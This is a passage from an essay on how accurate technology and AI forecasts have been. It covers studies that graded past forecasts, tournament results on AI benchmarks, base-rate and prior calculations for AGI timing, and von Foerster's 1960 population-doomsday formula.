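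Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers whether they expected that many to come true or meant only that each had a good chance. They followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which they suggested odds of up to five to one in favour, a probability of about 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier still. On that reading, they expected at least 90 hits and got about 45, which is severe overconfidence. Their hit rate alone would not have shown this, since 45 out of 100 would be a fine result for forecasters who had expected only that many.

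In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) took forecasts from government documents and other sources and examined which features made them accurate. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones, even though the rule allows longer-range forecasts a wider margin of error. Of the nine features compared, only the length of the forecast period and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did best overall. Forecasts that relied on experts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, so experts seem to be better at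 predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report a far better record. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions, with at least four grading each one, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communications and information processing averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

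In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right on a little less than half of their unambiguous predictions, and Heinlein on about a quarter. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, published the same year by the software engineer Dan Luu, assessed well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list. Luu judged that most of those he could grade were right about a tenth of the time or less.

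| | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book of 1967 | 33 | Average grade of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, shorter | Many sources | 1 to 10 | Event within 30% of the distance, early or late | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer | Many sources | 11 or more | Same rule | 14% |
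| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | 20 to 30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Arb Research | Several hundred by three novelists | Mostly decades | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | About 45% for two, 25% for one |
| Luu | Well-known futurists | Mostly decades | Right on his own strict reading | Mostly 10% or less |

### Why the rates are so far apart

The gap between 14% and 76% is the most puzzling, because both figures concern technology more than ten years ahead. Much of it probably comes from different rules for counting a prediction as correct. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a laser-guided tank shell for 2020, and an army had one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, since the shell existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would not, because the shell came 15 years early and their margin of 30% allows only seven and a half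 years on a 25-year forecast.

Kott and Perconti also set a lower bar for what has to exist. They counted a system if it had passed its tests, or if it was on sale or in experimental use in any technologically developed country. This was sensible, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment, and Kott and Perconti wanted to measure technology separately from politics. But the same rule applied to AI would count a single working demonstration as a success, however few people used it. Some of their statements were forecasts that a technology would *not* exist, such as laser weapons on ground or air platforms. The graders worked for the Army, which pays for the kind of research that these forecasts help to justify. The grades may still be right, but a second panel from outside the Army would make the 76% figure more convincing.

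Every study also discards some forecasts before grading the rest. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague, and removed caveats from those they kept, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". Dropping vague statements probably raises the score, and removing caveats probably lowers it. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger project that extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific and complete enough to assess, but the team could check only 1,055 against later evidence, so the accuracy of more than half of the original 2,279 is unknown.

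*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of why old forecasts are hard to grade. A 1964 forecast had "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast is. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to check. The level in 2000 was about 370, and it passed 380 around 2005. A strict grader would call that forecast false, but under the 30% rule it succeeded with more than three years to spare.

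Muehlhauser also complains, more generally, that success rates are hard to interpret without some idea of how difficult the forecasts were. One study he lists, of mental health care over thirty years, found 13 of 18 forecasts correct. Nine of the forecasts were that something would happen and nine that something wouldn't, so tossing a coin would have produced nine correct answers on average. Most collections don't allow even that comparison. He commissioned the Fye study's researchers to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts only, and found its results difficult to learn from as well.

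For these reasons, it would be a mistake to average the table into a base rate of about 40%. Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same grader applies the same rule. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they were made. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, against 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technology were similarly more accurate than others, and Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robots.

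Albright guesses that computing forecasts did better because computing already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost by 1967, which forecasters could extend. AI has similar trends, which would put its forecasts in the better group. But a forecast that most adults will stop being able to keep up with computers differs from a forecast that computers will be cheap and everywhere, because it has no comparable trend to extend.

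### Forecasts that were too slow

Nearly all of these studies start with predictions and check whether they came true. Kott and Perconti point out that this leaves out the opposite failure, when a technology arrives that nobody predicted. Forecasting tournaments can catch some of these misses, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and participants must give a probability for every outcome.

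The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI results that were better than most participants expected.

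| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions on long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The clearest case is the mathematical olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Bad luck could explain one such surprise, but across all four questions superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The same general improvement in language models drove all four results, so the forecasts were closer to one large misjudgement than to four.

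The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So the low AI forecasts don't reflect a general tendency to underestimate technology. As in Albright's figures and in Kott and Perconti's, information technology progressed more, relative to expectations, than technology that needs new plants and machinery.

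Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two very simple rules over the 38 questions, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have worked poorly on the AI questions, but for most things, predicting no surprises usually works best.

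The Forecasting Research Institute has seen the same error since. In November and December 2025, it asked a panel of experts to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on the test.

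A reader noted in a comment under the article that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the total solved by AI systems by two. Each problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so the test is imprecise. Still, experts had forecast five solved problems for 2030, and AI reached that number in weeks.

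Not all forecasts are underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people about the coming year. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter and its author's posts. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents' median forecasts for five tests were as follows.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
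|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

They were close on two, too low on two and too high on one. Among the 421 respondents, those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting three years ahead, as the 2022 tournament required, especially since OpenAI had announced scores for a new model shortly before most respondents answered.

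### Machines and their effects

The survey for 2025 also asked about AI's effects on the world, and those forecasts were less accurate, with errors in both directions. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the gap came from an outdated starting figure in the question, but even a correct figure and the faster growth rates that respondents mentioned would have given only about $19 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about safety to push the figure much higher.

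Those two numbers are consistent with both an enthusiast's view that AI matters more than people think and a sceptic's view that customers paid for it while the public barely noticed. They fit poorly with any simple rule that forecasts about society predict change sooner than it happens.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped a little at most, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Forecasts that things would stay the same were no more accurate than forecasts of change, so these results don't support treating "nothing much will happen" as the safe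 answer.

Less accurate predictions are not necessarily too early. The evidence that they tend to be too early is mainly examples such as Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the judgement of people who have read many old predictions. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser has the impression that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become feasible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences. He thinks respectable opinion in each period almost always underestimated what would be possible. But Fye and colleagues found that technical forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Some social changes also came faster than expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the examples of mobile phones and, before them, computers, whose success surprised even some of their makers.

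Records show that since 2022, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of skill. It is plausible that forecasts of social upheaval give dates that are too early, and there are good examples of this, but nobody has counted them as carefully, partly because people who predict upheaval seldom write anything precise enough to count.

Famous predictions are also an unrepresentative sample. Those in the table of AI forecasts are there because they were bold, came from well-known people and in most cases failed. An exact date can also help make a prediction famous, as with the 1960 calculation that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Sceptics have made famous failed predictions too, including a Boeing engineer's claim that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than one that held ten people. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous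 AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, including one from a critic of the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

Ordinary researchers at the time often held quite different views. In the early 1970s, around when *Life* quoted Minsky, the British computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed people in the field, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. He asked about ten times as many people as have left us public predictions from before 1980. Yet a database like Armstrong and Sotala's counts a whole survey as one prediction, the same as one man's remark to a reporter. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the question, going back to 1972, and the combined forecast in every one was for after 2030, so none of those dates has passed yet.

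## How much should past failures count against a present claim?

People who doubt that 2026 was the last normal year can point to many earlier predictions that the existing order would end. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming, all of which many people expected to destroy industrial civilization, and ends with the fear of AI. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, gives a similar list for new technologies before arguing against it. The list includes predictions that television would stop people from reading and coffee shops would destroy the social order, and Socrates's claim that books would weaken the memory. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears of AI doom to the fears about coffee.

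A careful sceptic would argue that announcements of upheaval are common, that nearly all have been wrong, and that the people who made the wrong ones also had evidence that looked good at the time. The sceptic wouldn't claim that these failures prove anything about AI, but a reader who can't tell in advance which announcement will be the exception should start with a low probability and ask for a lot of evidence before raising it.

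The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls the comparison with coffee a "coffeepocalypse" argument, objects that one failed prediction is no evidence against a different one. People also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tension in Europe before the First World War. An example of a false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which people already know. A sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and Alexander doubts that anyone has counted. He concedes that his own side uses a similar argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but Alexander says this is no better as evidence that superintelligent AI is possible.

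He is right about lists, because anyone who looks for failed predictions will find plenty, whether they make up 20% of the total or 95%. But the sceptic's argument still works with a count of successes and failures instead of a list, and some counts exist for dated technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of longer-range forecasts came true on time, which is a reason to start with a low probability.

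The usual lists of failed predictions also include predictions of ruin, which are a poor match for a claim about the last normal year, because that claim predicts change and change needn't mean ruin. Machines put hand weavers out of work, and Alexander notes that coffee houses helped revolutionaries to organise, as kings had feared. Civilization survived both, but a writer who had predicted only that life would change would have been right.

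Past failures also count more heavily against the year a claim names than against the claim that AI will change everything. Suppose twenty writers each name a different year from 2020 to 2039 as the last normal one, all meaning the same thing by "normal". At least nineteen must be wrong, even if the one who named 2031 is right. By the end of 2030, ten would already have failed, and a reader would have seen the same ten failures whether the change was a year away or never coming.

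### Choosing the reference class

The prior for a claim about 2026 depends heavily on the reference class. One possible class is dated predictions of human-level AI. All 15 of those in Armstrong and Sotala's database whose dates had passed were wrong. If we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard way to avoid concluding that something is impossible, the next such prediction has a 1 in 17 chance of being right, or about 6%.

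Another possible comparison is with general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, as electricity did. By that comparison, a large change is likely but its date is uncertain. Electric motors took roughly forty years to become standard in factories. If AI's effects are equally likely to become plain in any year of a similar period, each year has a 2.5% chance of being when that happens.

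A third candidate is changes in the growth rate of the world economy, such as those that followed farming and industry. Two such changes in about 12,000 years gives a chance of 1 in 6,000 a year. But technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, so a year in 3000 BC gave far less opportunity for such a change than a year does now. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, also assumes two transformative events but makes each year's chance proportional to that year's technological progress. Its upper limit is 1 in 130.

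| Reference class | Basis of the figure | Chance for a single year |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of human-level AI | 15 failures in 15, plus one imaginary success and one imaginary failure | 6% |
| General-purpose technologies | A change spread evenly over 40 years | 2.5% |
| Changes in world growth, weighted by technological progress | Two events, Davidson's upper limit | 0.77% |
| Changes in world growth, by the calendar | Two events in 12,000 years | 0.017% |

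The highest figure is about 350 times the lowest, although the arithmetic is correct in every row. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 6% is the chance that a predictor is right, while the 2.5% assumes that the change will come. But a sceptic and an enthusiast can each choose a row in good faith, and then their argument about AI becomes an argument about reference classes, which forecasters call reference class tennis.

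Many people call this style of reasoning the "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo writes that he once urged people to use it far more than they naturally would, but now thinks the concept does more harm than good. The term originally meant calculating how often similar events happened in similar situations. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo compiled a long list of other methods that people, himself included, had come to call by the same name. He doesn't object to the methods themselves, but recommends dropping the term and saying precisely which method one means.

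His advice is useful here because the methods differ so much in strength. "The outside view is that this is hype" might rest on a count of expired predictions, an analogy with the dot-com bubble, or a feeling that confident people are usually wrong. The count is evidence others can check, but the analogy is a single hand-picked case, so Alexander's objection applies to it in full.

### Seventy years without success

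Davidson's report gives a way to calculate how much past failures should lower an estimate. He forecasts AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at the same cost or less. AGI isn't the same event as the end of normal life, but the method works for any single event that people have long expected.

He starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of N days, the rule puts the chance that it will rise tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). Applied to the 64 years without AGI from 1956, when AI research had its founding workshop, to 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 that AGI arrives in the next year, and 20% that it arrives by 2036. But the rule starts at 50%, which is too high. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and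 91% within ten.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n/v)

where v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. A small v means that failures lower it quickly. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. His central estimate for the first-year chance is 1 in 300. With v = 1 and 70 years of failure by the end of 2026, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, or about 0.27%.

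To get the chance over ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each year:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

The chance of at least one success is the remainder, 10/379, or about 2.6%.

For somebody who thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries, seventy years of failure have lowered the annual chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, a drop of less than a fifth. For somebody who began with Laplace's 50%, the same record lowers it to 1.4%. So past failures count heavily against people who expected quick success and only lightly against everybody else. Davidson similarly argues that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have been relying mainly on a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, not on the failures since 1956.

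The result also depends on the start date. Davidson considers 2000 as an alternative, because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable at roughly that time, and failures before then might be weak evidence. The table applies his formula, with v = 1, as of the end of 2026.

| First-year chance | 2027, counting from 1956 | Ten years, counting from 1956 | 2027, counting from 2000 | Ten years, counting from 2000 |
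|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 3.6% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 0.79% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 0.31% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

The start date makes a large difference only when the first-year chance is high, so the result depends almost entirely on the first column. Davidson bases his choice of first-year chance on four reference classes. The one he finds most informative is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and arrives at about 1 in 300 after adjusting for having picked successes. Mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI least, give about 1 in 170. The other two classes give upper limits, including the 1 in 130 for transformative events. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours a range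 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

In 2021 he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with other plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. The estimate is higher than calendar years alone would suggest because he also ran the model with researchers' working years and computing power. Both were growing fast, so a single calendar year could contain many "tries".

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, dismissed the model as useless on the grounds that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson answers that if the forecaster fixes the chance of success over the first twenty years at, say, 10%, it hardly matters whether a trial is a year or a month. This answer is only partial, because the forecaster still has to choose the 10%.

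The model also leaves out evidence about how close AI researchers are to AGI. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. It could now make them too low, because the systems of 2026 are much stronger.

### Gott's estimate

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed an even simpler method, which needs only the current age of the thing in question. He assumed that an observer arrives at a random moment in its life. That moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half, in which case the thing will last for another third to three times its current age. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, so the method gave it a 50% chance of lasting between about three and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

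Under Gott's method, something that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. AI research has gone 70 years without AGI, so the chance that this period ends is 1/71 for 2027 and 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years. The method gives a 50% chance that it ends between about 2050 and 2236, with 25% on either side. These chances are almost the same as those from Laplace's rule because both methods leave out the knowledge that ambitious projects tend to take a long time.

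A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online discussion of Davidson's work, argues that Gott's method should give an earlier date because far more people ask when AI will arrive now than did in 1960. If their number doubles at regular intervals until AGI arrives, the typical person asking lives just one doubling before it does. But this assumes that interest keeps growing until then. Interest could instead grow for years and then collapse, and people in the middle of that boom would have drawn the same conclusion.

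### Updating on the evidence

None of these figures accounts for what AI can do. To include that evidence, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the change were imminent than if it weren't. A chance of 1 in 370 is odds of 1 to 369. Evidence with a ratio of 10 makes the odds 10 to 369, a probability of about 2.6%, and a ratio of 50 makes them 50 to 369, or about 12%. An even chance requires a ratio of 369.

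The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) writes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, on reasonable assumptions, and that statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive". Two independent trials with the same result would therefore give a ratio of about ten, and a ratio of fifty would take between three and four trials.

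Impressive test results often fall well short of that. Suppose AI systems would be 95% likely to pass some hard exam by now if normal life were about to end, and 50% likely if it would continue for decades. The ratio is 1.9, which raises 0.27% to about 0.5%. People tend to ask how well a result fits their story and forget to ask how likely it would be if the story were false. OpenAI engineers' use of an early model to help with its own training fits Little's story well, but programmers would use any good coding tool on their own projects even if the story were false.

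A ratio of ten requires evidence that would rarely appear unless the change were close. For Little's definition, this might be independent measurements showing that AI had halved the time between one generation of models and the next, twice in a row, without extra staff or computing power. If the chance of seeing that were 60% when big changes were about to come faster than people could keep up with, and 6% otherwise, the ratio would be ten. The 6% is the harder number to defend, because there is no sample of cases from which to estimate it.

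Missing evidence can also lower the odds of a claim. If the end of normal life were a year away, employers would probably have begun to change how they hire. Suppose the chance of seeing no clear sign of this were 40% if the change were a year away and 80% if it were far off. Seeing no sign would then halve the odds that the change is a year away.

Forecasters most easily overestimate the probability by counting the same evidence several times. If five benchmark scores each had a likelihood ratio of 2 and were independent, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, enough to raise a probability of 0.27% to 8%. But a better general model usually improves all five scores at once. Once the first score has shown that the model is better, the other four are about equally likely whether or not the change is near, so their ratios are close to 1. The combined ratio stays near 2, and the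 probability near 0.5%. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by asking how surprising each new result is, given the results already counted.

A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice, once in the prior and again when updating it. Davidson's 8% already includes the expected growth in computing power, so a forecaster who starts there can't treat that growth as a new reason to go higher.

### Is any particular time likely to be special?

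Some sceptics argue from the length of history rather than from a record of failed predictions. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer allows that people could live at a special time but calls this an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence, since nearly everyone overrates the importance of their own period. Alexander's reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, quotes deBoer's calculation, which takes human existence as 300,000 years and a long life as 100 years, so one such life covers one three-thousandth of the total.

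That prior would be reasonable if the event were equally likely in every year. But someone who reasoned this way in 1960, three years after the first satellite reached orbit, would have given a first Moon landing within a lifetime about the same 1 in 3,000 chance.

MacAskill asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. His prior treats each person as a random draw from everybody who ever exists, just as a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim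 is true than if it is false, and he thinks the informal arguments about AI are nowhere near strong enough.

MacAskill also finds the conclusion "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but a pack dealt in perfect order makes people suspect that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their own reasoning. To show how important the present can seem, MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser to the ancient Chinese state of Qin, who told his ruler that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages" to unify the world. The example is awkward for his argument because Qin did conquer its rivals within about two decades, and China had emperors until 1912.

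MacAskill thinks the best argument for the present being unusually influential is that the economy is growing extraordinarily fast. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth can only last a short time. Important inventions are more likely to come during such a period, but this argument doesn't favour the present century over the next few. In his original 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, though he admitted that the numbers felt made-up and unstable.

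The philosopher Toby Ord replied under that post that the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of prior. Some events, such as human extinction or one group permanently fixing its values, can happen only once and rule out later ones. Ord argues that the prior for such events should be higher for early times than for late ones, and he prefers a rule similar to Laplace's. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, which gives the next century a chance of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. Counting human lives instead of centuries raises the chance to between 2.5% and 5%, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Evidence of ordinary strength could raise a prior of that size to 10% or more.

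MacAskill answers that Ord's prior depends heavily on the choice of reference class and would have made it very probable that the most influential people were in the past. He also sees no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen criticizes MacAskill's arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence.

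MacAskill and Ord disagree partly because MacAskill is ranking people against everyone who will ever live, while Ord is estimating when a one-off event will happen. A claim about the last normal year is closer to Ord's question. A year can be the last of its kind without being the most important in history, so MacAskill's one in a hundred million isn't the right prior for Little's claim. But Ord's figures are for a whole century. Spread evenly, even his 5% comes to 0.05% a year, about a fifth of the 0.27% from Davidson's formula.

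## How does a growth curve yield a date?

To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster measures how fast something has grown, assumes the growth will continue in the same way, and calculates when it will reach a chosen level. That level can even be infinity. According to a formula from 1960, the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The population formula of 1960

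Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the ordinary equation for a growing population,

dN/dt = aN

where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that people are different because they communicate. A bigger population can cooperate on a larger scale and make its surroundings less dangerous, so its growth rate might rise with its size:

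a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation and solving it gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, which they called doomsday. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of five and a half years on either side, which was too wide to identify a month or a day.

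In the 1960 formula, k is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 64 years to go, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after it 16, then 8, and so on. These times never add up to more than 64 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into those 64 years. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes equally long.

A savings account shows the same difference. At a fixed 5% a year, £100 grows for ever but is always a finite sum. If the interest rate instead rises in proportion to the balance, the bank pays 5% on £100, 10% once the balance reaches £200 and 20% at £400. With continuous compounding, the balance becomes infinite after exactly 20 years. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. It means only that the equation must stop describing the account, or the population, at some point before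 then.

Von Foerster and colleagues tried to show that their doomsday date was reliable by calculating what earlier rulers could have predicted from the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne's date would have been within 300 years of theirs, Elizabeth I's within 110 and Napoleon's within 30. No doomsday had happened to check any of these dates against, so the shrinking gaps don't show that the forecasts were improving. The team also ran the formula backwards, half in fun, and found that the first human being would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

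### Where the population left the curve

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |

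For 1 July 2026, the formula gives about 480 billion people. Even with doomsday moved to the latest date in the stated margin of error and the other constants unchanged, it gives over 15 billion for 2020, which is far too high. The margin described how well the data fixed the position of this curve, assuming the curve was the right one.

Sources differ on when the formula stopped fitting the population data. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts the break around 1993, which is about when the formula overtakes the UN's count. Yakovenko, who fits slightly different constants to newer data, puts it after 2000. The mismatch was visible in the growth rate by 1977, more than fifteen years before it showed in the total. The formula's growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), which passes 2% a year in 1977 and keeps climbing, while the actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen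 below 2% by 1977.

Someone watching only the total would have thought the formula was doing well, or was even too cautious. According to IBTimes UK, it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's online publication list, *Papers on World Population*, includes a 1975 article titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

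*Science* printed two batches of readers' letters about the paper in 1961. Critics objected that the model left out practical limits on how fast people can multiply. Von Foerster and colleagues replied in April 1962 under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection usually means a statement of what will follow if a trend continues, while a forecast means a statement of what will happen. They had put such a condition directly under the title of their original article, writing that population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown".

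The distinction is fair, but such a projection can't be wrong, because any failure just shows that the trend didn't continue. They also went beyond projection at one point by expressing "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe in the infinite population and was using it to argue for birth control. He wanted a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, for instance by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

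Yakovenko's re-analysis covers the years from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1/N against time, where N is population, because this turns the 1960 curve into a straight line falling to zero and makes any departure from it easy to see. He finds that the data follow a straight line only between about 1700 and 2000. Extending that line gives a singularity in 2030, only a few years from the 1960 date. Before 1700, population grew much more slowly than the formula requires.

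To describe what happened after 2000, he changes the formula to

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

The extra term τ, which he puts at 32 years, stops the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero. The population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite, and falls as steeply as it rose, to about 5.8 billion in 2062. The UN, which builds its projections from births and deaths in each country, expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's data put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023, and at the recent growth of roughly 70 million a year, it has probably passed his maximum already. His curve predicted even the next three years poorly, although it fits the past three centuries very well.

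Another re-analysis he discusses shows that such data fix a date only loosely. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and found values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for the exponent k, so a modest change in the exponent moved the end of the curve by twenty years.

### A Tuesday in 2034

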